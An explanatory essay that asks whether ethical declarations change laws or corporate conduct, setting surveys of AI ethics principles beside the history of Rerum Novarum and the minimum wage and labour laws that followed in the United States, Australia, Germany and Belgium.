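# Do ethical declarations on AI change laws or corporate behaviour? The record of AI principles compared with papal social encyclicals

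## What counts as an ethical declaration, and how to tell whether one changed anything

An ethical declaration is a public statement of moral principles that creates no legal duty by itself. Companies, governments, churches and professional bodies all issue them. They have issued several hundred on artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 2010s, usually as short lists of values such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Popes have written letters on labour, property and the social order since 1891, so legislators, judges and employers have had more than a century to act on those letters or ignore them. In 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first such letter, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to human dignity in the age of AI.

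People disagree about whether ethical declarations change laws or corporate behaviour. The question is hard to settle because a law that follows a declaration might have passed without it. Most AI declarations are also less than ten years old, so nobody can know yet which will have a lasting effect. That is the main reason to compare them with papal social encyclicals, whose consequences historians can trace over decades. The comparison only works if the same terms and standard of proof are used for both.

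### What the terms mean, and who has to listen

An encyclical is a letter from the pope to the Church, and often to everyone, that teaches but does not make civil law. Adibuah (2026), in *EWTN News explains*, writes that popes once addressed encyclicals only to bishops, that Leo XIII reached a wider audience in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, on capital and labour, and that from *Pacem in Terris* (1963) onwards popes increasingly addressed "all men of goodwill". *Rerum Novarum* was the first social encyclical, meaning one on economic, political or social questions. Social encyclicals are a small share of the total. Popes have written nearly 300 encyclicals since 1740, according to The Catholic Weekly's *What exactly is an encyclical?*, and Adibuah notes that eleven of Leo XIII's 88 are about the rosary.

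Under canon law, Catholics owe an encyclical "a religious submission of the intellect and will", which Adibuah explains as a presumption that the pope is teaching the truth. This is a strong obligation on a Catholic senator or factory owner as a believer, but it does not bind the senate or the factory. Its strength also varies within a single text. In *A Lost Opportunity*, Gregg complains that people often attach major importance to Church judgments that depend on the circumstances of their time. In the compendium of social doctrine he was reviewing, the Vatican (2006) leaves the detail to lawmakers, describing civil law as drawing "consequences of a concrete and contingent nature" from a moral law that reason establishes for all people. A Catholic legislator can therefore accept a pope's principle about just pay and still vote against a particular wage bill.

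AI principles are a short list of values that a company, state or international body says should govern AI. Issuers are often vague about whom they mean to guide. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents, of which 24 were for the issuer's own members or staff, 27 were for several audiences, and 13 named no audience. A company can choose to discipline an employee who ignores its principles, but an outsider generally has no way to enforce them. The 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, carry political weight with the governments that adhere to them. Those governments include non-members such as Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

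A voluntary commitment is narrower than a list of values. A named company promises to do specified things, and it faces no legal penalty for breaking its word. The advantage is that outsiders can check whether the company did what it promised.

AI principles and voluntary commitments are soft law, meaning norms that are meant to guide conduct but that no court can enforce. Binding law, such as the EU's AI Act, consists of statutes, regulations, treaties and court rulings that somebody can enforce. Soft law and binding law can cover the same subject. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists both the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers and the Council of Europe's AI convention in its tracker of AI rules, but the code is voluntary guidance, while the convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it.

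### Hundreds of documents, a handful of values

The survey by Jobin and colleagues, which closed in April 2019, is dated but still the usual starting point. Of its 84 texts, 88 per cent had appeared after 2016. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18, and no African or South American country had issued its own. Later surveys are larger. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 documents from 37 countries, and *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) covers 436, selected from 730 candidates.

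These totals depend as much on search methods as on how many documents exist. Gornet and colleagues included only final, English-language documents that an earlier review or repository had already listed, and they excluded anything binding, purely technical or purely descriptive, so their count of 436 is a minimum. Such lists are also hard to keep current. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit, ran its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* without dedicated funding and stopped taking submissions in April 2024. The inventory is now an archive of 167 guidelines.

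The declarations repeat many of the same values. In the 2019 survey, transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No value appeared in all 84. Gornet and colleagues found privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and safety in every earlier review they compared. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), which reviews 54 declarations from 2017 to 2025, also lists fairness, accountability, privacy and societal well-being among the most widely shared values.

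The documents agree less than the numbers suggest, because they use the same word for different ideas. Corrêa and colleagues cite one document in which fairness means that AI provides opportunities for everyone and another in which it means that AI does no unjust harm. Dignity and solidarity, which are close to the centre of Catholic social teaching, appeared in only 13 and six of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey. The two kinds of declaration also have few authors in common. Of the 200 documents in the 2023 survey, the only one from a religious institution was the Rome Call for AI Ethics, from the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life.

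Few of the documents called for binding rules. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98 per cent of them as soft law, while 4.5 per cent proposed something stricter (a document could do both). The small share written by governments, which alone can make binding law, explains little of this. Governments wrote 24 per cent of the sample, and only 18.7 per cent of their documents proposed legally binding regulation.

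### From statement to conduct

For a declaration to change anything, an intermediary must first take it up. An intermediary is a person or organisation that turns a declaration into a bill, ruling, contract term or company procedure. Its work must produce a legal or corporate instrument with actual requirements, and somebody must enforce that instrument, such as a labour inspector or an internal board with the power to stop a product. Finally, people must act differently from how they would have acted without the declaration.

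A declaration can fail at any of the four steps after the statement, so even generous odds at each step multiply into poor odds overall. If each step succeeded half the time, one declaration in sixteen would complete all four.

Some declarations have no effect because nobody with power inside the organisations they address takes them up. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) notes that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement the ethics guidelines of the IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers. Many of the companies' engineers were IEEE members, but they did not set company policy.

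Most AI guidelines lack enforcement. Of the more than 160 that Haas and Gießler had compiled, only ten had practical enforcement mechanisms. Oversight was also rare in the documents where a reader would most expect it. AlgorithmWatch's *Ethical AI guidelines* examined 21 voluntary commitments, quality seals and similar promises in 2019, and only three mentioned any oversight or quality control. As *Ethics Without Teeth?* points out, a principle such as fairness could appear in every country's declaration and still have no enforcement mechanism anywhere. Even a law with inspectors and penalties may leave conduct unchanged because firms already complied.

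A declaration can also change behaviour without first changing the law. An employer might read an encyclical and raise wages, for example. The Vatican regards this personal route as the one that counts, since it holds that social changes last only if they rest on "resolute changes in personal conduct". Public embarrassment can also provide some of the pressure that a court would. AlgorithmWatch argues that when an organisation vows to follow guidelines, its own employees, advocacy groups and academics can try to hold it to the vow. Neither route leaves as clear a trace as a statute, so anybody who looks only at laws will undercount the effects of declarations.

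Critics use the term "ethics washing" when an issuer adopts ethical language to improve its image or put off regulation, without changing its conduct or intending to. According to de Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, the term is modelled on "green washing" and implies a motive as well as a failure, so it does not apply to a firm that tried to change and fell short.

### Four tests of attribution

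Attributing a change to a declaration means showing that the declaration caused it, not merely that the change came afterwards. This requires a judgement about what would have happened without the declaration, which nobody can observe directly. The evidence is therefore indirect, and four kinds are worth looking for.

Borrowed wording is the easiest evidence of influence to find. If a court ruling on wages repeats an unusual phrase from *Rerum Novarum*, the judge had presumably read the encyclical, or read somebody who had. Common words are less useful. "Transparency" in an AI law can't be traced to any one declaration, because 73 of 84 declarations used the idea by 2019, whereas "solidarity" would narrow the search to a few. Even a distinctive phrase may be decoration that a drafter added after the decision was made. The words may also come from a source other than a declaration. AlgorithmWatch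 reports that Microsoft ghostwrote an EU policy on data centres. Looking for borrowed wording also misses ideas that were rephrased, and a politician in a secular republic has good reason to rephrase an idea taken from a pope.

The best evidence of motive is the testimony and papers of the people who made the decision. Minutes, drafts and letters can show what a minister was reading and which arguments she found persuasive. Papers from before the decision are more reliable than memoirs, because people looking back like to credit respectable sources. Companies seldom open their files. This evidence also tends to miss indirect influence. A minister may take an argument from a union leader who learned it in a parish study group, and never know that it came from an encyclical.

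Timing is better evidence against influence than for it. A declaration cannot have influenced a law whose text was final before it appeared, but a law that came later may have had other causes. Corrêa and colleagues found that nearly two thirds of the documents they studied came out between 2017 and 2019, and they cite a count in which AI-related bills rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. They also list events that may explain the burst of interest in AI ethics: the 2016 findings of racial bias in COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending; the first death caused by a self-driving Uber, in 2018; and the Cambridge Analytica data scandal of the same year. Those events could have produced both the principles and the bills. Timing also misses slow effects, such as a doctrine that students learn in one decade and write into law three decades later.

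The strongest test in principle is a comparison with places or firms that the declaration did not reach, because it comes nearest to showing what would have happened without it. If similar countries without the declaration passed similar laws, the declaration probably was not the cause. Good comparisons are scarce. Companies that sign a pledge may already be inclined to do what it contains, and Catholic regions differ from Protestant ones in much more than their reading of encyclicals. De Laat examined 24 AI companies that had committed themselves to principles and concluded that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps to implement them. He included no uncommitted companies, so the study can show that those firms acted but not that the commitment made them act. The test can also miss a real effect if firms that never signed copy those that did, because the two groups then look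 alike.

No single test settles whether a declaration changed anything. A case is persuasive when tests with different weaknesses agree. For example, a bill might use a distinctive phrase from the declaration, its drafter might have discussed the declaration in letters at the time, and otherwise similar neighbouring states might have passed no such law.

### Two standing traps

Declarations often record a consensus that is already forming. A committee that needs everyone's signature writes down what its members can already accept, so it is unsurprising that the lists of AI principles are so similar. Governments that sign such a text may have been going to legislate anyway. If so, the law will match the declaration's wording and come after it, and officials may sincerely cite the declaration, even though it did not change the outcome. Comparing cases can help avoid giving the declaration too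 much credit. It also helps to ask what exactly the declaration changed, because it may still have affected when a law passed or which definitions went into it, even if the law would have passed anyway.

Accounts of a declaration's influence can also mislead, because the people who give them usually have a stake in the answer. A church would like its teaching to have mattered, and a company facing regulation would like its principles to look effective. Advocates of statutes have a stronger case if voluntary principles have failed, and opponents of a law may exaggerate a pope's part in it to discredit the law.

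The scholarly literature on AI principles leans towards the critics. One author quoted in *Ethics Without Teeth?* calls the principles "a dangerous distraction". Hagendorff, who reviewed 22 guidelines in 2020, asked whether they affect human decisions in AI development and answered "No, most often not". *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is more careful. It reports limited evidence that the documents have changed how developers design AI systems, though it too argues for an alternative, one that starts from what users want. Limited evidence does not show that nothing changed, especially when few people have looked. In 2021, de Laat found very little literature on how companies put their AI principles into practice.

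## Rerum Novarum and minimum wages in the United States and Australia

The United States adopted a national minimum wage in 1938. In Australia, a single minimum covered most of the workforce by the 1920s. Admirers of *Rerum Novarum* claim some of the credit in both countries. In the United States, they can point to two priests and a future nun who did much of the work for the minimum wage. Their case in Australia depends largely on a phrase in a judgment by a Protestant judge.

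### What Leo XIII asked for

In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII argued that a wage could be unjust even if the worker had agreed to it, which employers at the time commonly denied. He wrote that work is personal, because a man's strength is his own, and that if it were only personal, he could accept any wage or none. But work is also necessary, because a poor man can stay alive only by earning, and he has a duty to stay alive. A worker who accepts too little because he fears something worse is therefore a "victim of force and injustice". Leo concluded that wages must not be "insufficient to support a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner".

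Read strictly, that standard covers one person. In the encyclical's next paragraph, Leo remarks that a man who earns enough to keep a wife and children in comfort will find it easy to save and buy property, but he does not plainly say that justice requires such a wage.

Leo's other requests were just as general. Working hours should not exceed what workers' strength allows, and miners should work shorter hours than others. Employers should keep children out of factories until their bodies and minds have developed enough. He thought women belonged by nature in the home. He said workers had a natural right to form unions, but told Catholics to set up their own if the existing ones endangered their faith. The letter gives no wage figure, number of hours or minimum age, and it does not call for a minimum wage law. Leo preferred to leave wages, hours and factory sanitation to "societies or boards",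 and wanted the state to lend its "sanction and protection" if circumstances required.

Leo XIII also spent a dozen paragraphs attacking socialism and made the inviolability of private property his first principle. The Manchester Guardian saw him as "a staunch Conservative", while the London Guardian, a separate paper, thought he had put the Church "definitely on the side of the labourer". Anyone who wanted to base a wage law on the encyclical had to work out the wage rates and how to administer them.

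### Ryan puts a price on the just wage

In the United States, John A. Ryan (1869–1945), a priest from a Minnesota farm family, calculated a living wage in dollars. His doctoral thesis in moral theology at the Catholic University of America, published in 1906 as *A Living Wage*, defined a living wage as one "adequate to a decent livelihood" and concluded that a family in an American city needed at least $600 a year. *The labor issue in the USA* (Graban, 2017) reproduces a wage series in which the average worker earned about that much, so a large share of labourers must have earned less.

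Hammond (2010) explains in *Strange Bedfellows* that Ryan began from Catholic premises, namely Leo's teaching and the belief that God made man in his own image. But Ryan had also studied economics and wrote for economists. Richard Ely, who had helped bring Protestant social reform into American economics, wrote the introduction to Ryan's book. Ely called the book the first attempt in English, as far as he knew, at a Roman Catholic system of political economy.

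By 1909 Ryan had a full legislative programme, which according to VCU Libraries included a legal minimum wage, an eight-hour day, unemployment insurance, public ownership of utilities and an income tax. In 1913 Minnesota passed a minimum wage law. Hammond says Ryan helped to draft it, and the Catholic magazine Commonweal credits him with drawing up the bill. No other American statute is so directly connected to the encyclical, because a leading interpreter of *Rerum Novarum* worked on the text himself. Ryan's papers include the Attorney General of Minnesota's *The Minnesota Minimum Wage Law, 1913* (1913), a pamphlet containing the act and an opinion on whether it was constitutional. The constitutionality of all such laws remained in question for the next 24 years.

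### The Oregon survey and wage commission

Oregon passed its law the same year, and its campaigners left a fuller record. In 1912 the Consumers' League of Oregon, a branch of a secular national organisation that campaigned for protective labour laws, set up a committee to investigate wages. Father Edwin O'Hara, a Portland pastor, chaired it. Caroline Gleason, who had trained in social work in Chicago and worked for the Catholic Women's League, ran the wage survey.

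Gleason later became a nun and wrote the history of the campaign, *Oregon Legislation for Women in Industry* (1931). By her account, the committee first planned to study the wages of family breadwinners and the cost of running their households. John Mitchell of the American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, advised it to study only women, because the information would be easier to get and a law easier to pass. The committee took his advice.

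The investigators published wage figures for about 5,000 women. Gleason and her assistants worked in 12 factories to check what they were told. They also asked women to list their expenses, visited boarding houses and collected food and clothing prices. They estimated that a self-supporting woman needed at least $10 a week all year round, excluding recreation or a summer holiday. Most earned considerably less, according to the Oregon History Project's *Social Welfare Survey*. Milliners and dressmakers, who had some of the worst practices, commonly hired girls as "apprentices" at $1 a week or less, used them for errands and simple sewing for a year, and dismissed them when they asked for real training or a real wage.

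The committee's bill made it unlawful to employ women at wages too low to cover the cost of living and keep them healthy. It did not set a wage itself, but left a commission of three, representing employers, employees and the public, to decide what wage met that standard in each occupation, after a conference of the interested parties and a public hearing. Employers who disobeyed faced fines of $25 to $100 and up to three months in jail, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and only three members of the House voted against it.

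O'Hara chaired the new commission and Gleason became its secretary. Within six months they had issued orders covering about 24,000 women. The weekly minimum was $9.25 in Portland's shops, $8.64 in its factories and $8.25 in most other work. All three were below $10, which was the least a woman could live on according to the survey. Gleason defends the compromise, arguing that the commission was also shortening hours, employers were hostile, and higher rates might have led to repeal. Some women had previously earned as little as $3. Paulson (2007) notes that even the revised orders of 1916 did not set a minimum as high as $10 for any occupation. The minimum rose to $13.20 in 1919, after wartime inflation.

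The orders changed what employers paid. Federal investigators compared pay in 40 stores before and after the first orders. Among experienced women, the share who earned exactly $9.25 rose from 8.4 to 22.4 per cent. The share who earned more than that also rose, from 40.6 to 44.8 per cent, so the stores had not cut higher wages to pay for the minimum. The share of girls under 18 on less than $6 a week fell from 26 per cent to under 1 per cent. The stores employed fewer women afterwards, but they also employed fewer men, whom the orders did not cover. The investigators attributed little, if any, of the women's job losses to the minimum wage. Gleason had good reason to report these results favourably, but the figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

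### From Stettler to the Fair Labor Standards Act

Frank Stettler, who made paper boxes in Portland, sued the commission, arguing that it was taking his property without due process of law. One of his employees, Elmira Simpson, also sued, arguing that it interfered with her freedom to make a contract. Both lost in the Oregon courts in 1913 and 1914. On appeal, the US Supreme Court split four to four in 1917. Louis Brandeis did not vote because he had worked on Oregon's defence before joining the Court. A tie leaves the lower court's judgment standing and sets no precedent, so the Oregon Encyclopedia overstates the result by calling it a ruling that the law was constitutional.

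In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), the Court struck down the minimum wage for women in Washington, DC, under a statute almost identical to Oregon's. The Oregon law still stood, but any employer could now expect to win a challenge to it. The state's Manufacturers and Merchants Association responded by pledging to obey the commission's rulings and to discourage court challenges to them. For the next 14 years the law worked partly as a voluntary commitment. The pledge cost employers little, because few still paid as little as the minimum. Of the 16,149 women in Gleason's figures for 1929, about three quarters earned $14 a week or more.

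The Supreme Court overruled *Adkins* by five votes to four in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), upholding Washington State's 1913 minimum wage act, which Gleason describes as modelled on Oregon's. A year later Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which set a national minimum of 25 cents an hour for men and women in the industries it covered. The Oregon Encyclopedia traces that act to the Oregon law. But Oregon was one source among many. Between 1912 and 1923, 16 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia passed minimum wage laws, according to *Monsignor John Ryan on the ethics and economics of minimum wage legislation* (Prasch, 2010). Congress also chose a flat hourly rate, whereas Oregon had used boards to work out the cost of living.

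Ryan could also influence Washington through the American bishops. After the First World War, their National Catholic War Council asked him to write the Bishops' Program of Social Reconstruction (1919). It called for minimum wage laws and caused controversy inside the Church, according to the Catholic World Report's *The Minimum Wage, Progressivism, and the Eucharist*. Graban finds some of its proposals in the laws of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Ryan worked with New Deal agencies, and Roosevelt, who had quoted the 1931 encyclical while campaigning, had him give the invocation at the 1937 inauguration. But the overlap in content proves little about the programme's influence, because non-Catholic progressives were asking for the same things. Catholic World Report itself describes the programme as a wish list of the progressive platform.

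### Would the American laws have come anyway?

The Oregon campaign began with the Consumers' League. Florence Kelley, the national organisation's secretary, asked for the survey committee, according to the Oregon History Project. She wanted a state where she could start her campaign for minimum wages, and the Oregon branch had impressed her in 1908, when the Supreme Court upheld the state's ten-hour day for women in *Muller v. Oregon*. The branch invited O'Hara to chair the committee, according to Bunting's *Fr. Edwin O'Hara (1881-1956)*, and also recruited Gleason, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia. If they had refused, the League would presumably have looked for somebody else.

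Oregon also had earlier laws to copy. New Zealand had regulated wages since 1894 and Australia since 1896. Britain set up wage boards in 1909, and Massachusetts created a minimum wage commission in 1912. Prasch writes that the American states modelled their laws on those of Australia, New Zealand and England. The Oregon commission resembles the boards that Leo recommended, but the Australian and British boards are a closer and better documented source.

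Gleason's own testimony supports the same conclusion. She calls *A Living Wage* "epoch-making", but she says the same of a 19-volume federal report on working women and children. She attributes the bill's easy passage to the committee's quiet methods, the moderate wording, the legislators' disgust at conditions in some factories, and the fact that Oregon's women had just won the vote. She doesn't mention the encyclical. This omission is some evidence against the encyclical's influence, because a nun might have been expected to give the Church more credit, although a federal bulletin was not an obvious place to discuss papal teaching.

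Catholic doctrine influenced the people who wrote the law more than it influenced the law's content. Ryan wanted a wage that would support a family, but the committee dropped its study of breadwinners on a union leader's advice. Oregon's judges then upheld the act as a protection for women's health and morals, relying heavily on *Muller*. They did not base their reasoning on a worker's natural right to a living, and the law did not cover men.

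Even the moral case for a minimum wage did not depend on the pope. Hammond's title refers to Ryan's unlikely allies, such as the British socialist Sidney Webb, who defended minimum wages on grounds of efficiency. Webb argued that the rest of society subsidised any employer who paid less than the cost of a worker's upkeep. In 1896 the Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall, who distrusted the idea, was already complaining that dockers, miners and cotton spinners were all calling for a living wage.

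A Catholic contribution is still plausible. O'Hara also came from a Minnesota farm, and the Archbishop of St Paul ordained him in 1905, when Ryan was teaching at the St Paul seminary. The encyclical had given priests like Ryan and O'Hara a reason to study wages and permission to campaign about them. Neither the United States nor Australia had a Catholic party like those in Europe to carry the teaching into a legislature, so individuals had to do it through secular organisations. The two priests' work may have helped the Minnesota and Oregon laws pass sooner or more easily. But American states would very probably have had minimum wages for women in the 1910s even if Leo had never written the encyclical.

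### The same letter in employers' hands

*What Rerum Novarum Did and Did Not Do* (Drake, 2025) argues that the encyclical helped American unions win public recognition, because their leaders could tell Catholic workers that the pope supported fair wages and healthy conditions. But the encyclical also attacked socialism, and during the Red Scares of 1917–1920 and 1945–1955 business leaders used it to discredit socialist demands as materialistic and atheistic. Drake partly blames the encyclical for labour's difficulty in extending its power beyond the workplace.

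This claim needs the same scrutiny as those of Leo's admirers. American employers had many reasons to attack socialism after the Russian Revolution and would have done so without the encyclical. It probably mattered most with Catholic workers, who might have ignored the same argument from an employer. Ryan's career shows that the condemnation left room for dispute over what counted as socialism. He rejected the collective distribution of goods but thought workers could own and manage their firm if each held shares as private property, and critics still accused him of socialism.

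### Harvester and "frugal comfort"

In Australia a judge took the decisive step. Under the Excise Tariff Act 1906, manufacturers of farm machinery were exempt from a duty if they paid wages that the president of the federal arbitration court declared "fair and reasonable". Parliament did not define those words. Henry Bournes Higgins, the court's president, chose H. V. McKay's Sunshine Harvester works near Melbourne as his test case and heard it over 20 days in 1907. He could think of no standard except "the normal needs of the average employee", regarded as a human being in a civilised community. Labourers at the factory earned six shillings a day, and Higgins ruled that a man with a wife and three children needed seven.

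His arithmetic was rough. The Fair Work Commission's official history, *Waltzing Matilda and the Sunshine Harvester Factory*, points out that he had only 11 household budgets, all from tradesmen and none from labourers, and that his figure of three children seems to have been a guess. The ruling lasted only until 1908, when the High Court struck down the act it rested on. Higgins nevertheless applied the seven shillings in his own court from that year. But the court made only 20 awards between 1905 and 1914, and most workers came under state tribunals, which often set six shillings a day. The states moved to the Harvester standard in the 1920s.

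The idea reached American reformers through lawyers. Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor, corresponded with Higgins for years and admired the Australian system. The Harvard Law Review published Higgins's account of it in 1915, and Frankfurter then helped defend Oregon's law before the Supreme Court.

The case for papal influence begins with the wording. Higgins wrote that a wage should provide "a condition of frugal comfort estimated by current human standards". This only slightly resembles the English text that the Vatican now publishes, where "frugal" describes the worker, but it is much closer to the English of 1891. Bishop John Hedley, the encyclical's principal English translator, wrote that year of a wage sufficient to support a labourer "in reasonable and frugal comfort", and Cardinal Manning used the same phrase. Higgins also denied that a man who takes low pay to avoid starvation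 has made a fair agreement, much as Leo called such a worker a victim of force.

Bob Hawke, a former prime minister, said that the judgment read like a rephrasing of *Rerum Novarum*, according to The Catholic Weekly's *The papal encyclical that helped set Australia's national wage* (2016). Michael Kirby, a former High Court judge, said that Higgins embraced Leo's ideas in the 1890s. *The Living Wage in Australia* (1996), a journal article, calls the standard "a secularization of Catholic ethics on wages" in its subtitle. Higgins also had Catholic connections. He supported Irish Home Rule and was on good terms with Archbishop Carr of Melbourne.

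The best case against the encyclical's influence on Higgins comes from a lecture published by Australian Catholic University (2017). The lecturer was a Jesuit, who had no obvious motive to play down a pope's influence. He doubted that Higgins, the son of a Church of Ireland clergyman, would have changed his views because of a papal letter, and he accepted a correlation but wanted more evidence of causation. The letters and writings by Higgins that he quotes refer to Plato, Walt Whitman and the Anglican theologian Richard Hooker, but not to Leo. Higgins told Frankfurter in 1916 that his court had found its principles in "the storehouse of justice and humanity", or had invented them. His silence about the encyclical is not conclusive, because sectarian feeling ran high in Victoria and a judge who wanted employers to accept his rulings had good reason not to cite the pope.

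Higgins could have picked up the phrase from the press or from conversation without reading the encyclical, or he could have put the two ordinary English words together himself. He quite possibly borrowed it, but nobody has produced a note or letter showing that he did.

Higgins would probably have reached the same result without the encyclical. Parliament had already required a "fair and reasonable" wage, and other Australians had described such a wage before Leo did. In 1890 Samuel Griffith, who later became the country's first chief justice, said that workers should receive enough for a reasonable standard of life. Higgins also had a precedent for the amount, since Melbourne's city council, 13 municipal councils and several other public bodies already paid their labourers at least seven shillings a day. Many labourers had earned the same in the boom of the 1880s, before the encyclical.

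## Rerum Novarum, Catholic parties and labour law in Europe

Unlike the United States, Belgium and Germany already had Catholic parties when *Rerum Novarum* appeared on 15 May 1891, along with Catholic newspapers and workers' clubs. A Catholic party governed Belgium from 1884 to 1914, and the Centre Party represented Catholics in the Reichstag, Germany's parliament. These mass organisations should have had the best chance of turning a papal letter into labour law. Belgian Catholics used the encyclical to win arguments inside their party, and labour laws followed some years later. In Germany, the main labour law of the period was almost finished when the encyclical came out.

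### Before May 1891

Most of the Catholic demands were a generation old. In 1869 Wilhelm Emmanuel von Ketteler, the bishop of Mainz, gave the German bishops a list that included an end to child labour, limits on factory hours, Sunday rest, care for disabled workers and state inspection of factories. *The Rise of Modern Catholic Social Teaching* (Beyer) notes that Leo XIII later called Ketteler "our great predecessor". In the 1880s the Fribourg Union, an international study circle mostly of Catholic laymen, worked out proposals on wages and state intervention, and Leo asked for reports on its work. *The Belated Manifesto Of Catholic Social Teaching* (Koç, 2026) concludes that Leo offered no new system of ideas but gave international standing to movements that were already active on their own.

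Governments had started legislating too. Under Otto von Bismarck, Germany introduced sickness insurance for workers in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability insurance in 1889. Austria's conservative government went further in the same decade, limiting hours in factories and mines, restricting the employment of women and young people, and introducing accident and sickness insurance (Grandner 2009, *Conservative Social Politics in Austria, 1880–1890*). Belgium passed its first law on women's and children's work in December 1889.

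The encyclical cannot have caused any of these laws. Catholic social thought might have influenced some of them, because Ketteler and others had been publishing since the 1860s. Admirers of *Rerum Novarum* often confuse the encyclical with Catholic social thought in general, and credit the letter with everything that Catholic reformers did before and after it.

Events in Belgium may have shaped the encyclical. In 1890 a Catholic congress at Liège supported state regulation of working conditions, while another at Angers, in France, opposed it. Gérard and Wynants (1994), in *Histoire du mouvement ouvrier chrétien en Belgique*, think it likely that this public quarrel led Leo to have the second draft reworked. The final version approved both mixed associations of workers and employers and workers-only associations, which earlier drafts had not mentioned. Belgian Catholics argued about workers-only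 associations for the next decade.

### Germany: a law seventeen days younger than the encyclical

Bismarck insured workers against sickness, accidents and old age, but he would not limit their hours. Factory rules dating from 1853 barred children under 12 from regular work and allowed six hours a day up to the age of 14 and ten hours up to 16. Older workers had no legal limit. In *Bismarck und der Arbeiterschutz*, Ayaß (2002) examined Bismarck's pencilled notes in the margins of ministry files and found that Bismarck worried less about German exports than about the wages that workers' families would lose. Bismarck called hours laws *Arbeiterzwang*, the coercion of workers.

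The Centre Party challenged him on the subject in the Reichstag in January 1882. For the rest of the decade, only the Centre and the Social Democrats supported a general limit on adults' hours. The Centre wanted a limit of eleven hours a day in factories, and the Social Democrats wanted ten in every trade. Neither proposal had a chance of a majority, but narrower measures passed easily. In June 1887 the Reichstag voted almost unanimously to keep schoolchildren out of factories, ban night and Sunday factory work for women, and limit married women to ten hours a day. In March 1888 it voted to restrict Sunday work throughout industry.

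Catholics supported these bills, but so did almost everybody else. Theodor Lohmann, a Protestant civil servant, wrote the Sunday bill without Bismarck's knowledge. He passed it to two deputies, a National Liberal and a Conservative, who presented it as their own. In November 1888, on Bismarck's instructions, the chamber that represented the state governments rejected both bills.

A new emperor and a wave of strikes in 1889 ended the deadlock. On 4 February 1890, Wilhelm II called for an international conference on workers' needs that "have come to light through the strikes of recent years" (*Kaiser Wilhelm II's Decree to Bismarck on Workers' Protection and Social Policy*, German History in Documents and Images). Bismarck lost office in March. Saxony had meanwhile drafted a bill based largely on the blocked bills of 1887 and 1888. The eventual law (*Gesetz, betreffend Abänderung der Gewerbeordnung*,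 Reichsgesetzblatt) is dated 1 June 1891, 17 days after the encyclical. It restricted Sunday work and, for the first time in Germany, the hours of adult women.

The encyclical therefore had almost no opportunity to influence the law's content, and influence in the other direction is more likely. *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* (2012), a sceptical essay in the Dominican journal New Blackfriars, argues that Wilhelm's conference, to which he invited the pope, helped prompt Leo to publish.

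The main German Catholic intermediaries also predate the encyclical. Franz Hitze, a priest who sat in the Reichstag for the Centre Party, published *Schutz dem Arbeiter!* ("Protection for the Worker!") in 1890. That year he also helped found the Volksverein, a Catholic association for popular education that had about 800,000 members by 1914. Its courses and pamphlets could spread the encyclical's teaching after 1891, so any effect on German law is more likely to appear in later statutes.

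The speeches of Catholic deputies do not settle whether Rerum Novarum influenced labour law. Dörr quotes a 1909 debate on the ten-hour day in which the Centre deputy Karl Trimborn argued that nobody had a greater interest in protecting workers than the minister of war, who needed fit recruits. Trimborn may have cared more about Catholic doctrine than about recruits, but he needed votes from people who did not share that priority.

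### Belgium: a league, a wider franchise and a pope who followed up

The founders of the Belgian Democratic League, a federation of Catholic workers' associations, settled its statutes on 30 March 1891, more than six weeks before *Rerum Novarum* appeared, although the League is often described as a product of the encyclical. Cotton workers in Ghent had formed Belgium's first Christian union in 1886 to oppose the socialists. Gérard and Wynants therefore treat the encyclical as one of several moments at which the Belgian movement took shape, rather than as its beginning.

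The letter nevertheless reached a large public. Belgian publishers quickly produced at least eight cheap pamphlet editions, one of which ran to 40,000 copies. Readers' understanding of it depended on who explained it. Of ten leading Catholic newspapers, six left wages out of their commentaries. A Jesuit economist, Auguste Castelein, described the encyclical as a simple philosophical statement with no practical bearing. The archbishop of Malines asked Rome whether an employer sinned by paying enough for a worker but not for his family. Cardinal Zigliara, who had helped to draft the encyclical, replied that this was not a sin, so a conservative employer could praise the letter without raising wages.

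Christian democrats, the reforming wing of Belgian Catholicism, read *Rerum Novarum* differently. Their local federations cited it in programmes that called for regulated hours, a minimum wage, compulsory insurance and the right to form workers-only unions. About 40 Catholic industrialists and priests organised against them in 1894. In a memorandum to the bishops, they opposed laws on wages, hours and insurance, rejected workers-only unions and complained that the League wanted to be the encyclical's only interpreter. This complaint is better evidence of the encyclical's influence than the League's own tributes. The employers would have preferred the bishops to think that the letter gave the League no support, and would hardly have mentioned it if the League's appeals to it had been failing.

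The timing of Belgium's social laws suggests that the encyclical could not bring them about alone. After the 1889 act on women and children, social legislation stalled until 1896, although the encyclical had been out for most of that time. The electorate changed in 1893, when parliament, during a general strike called by the socialists, gave all adult men the vote, with extra votes for some heads of families, property owners and educated men. The election of 1894 brought a strong group of socialists into the Chamber, along with about a dozen Christian democrats. Parliament then regulated workshop rules in 1896, gave unions legal personality in 1898 and established Sunday rest in 1905.

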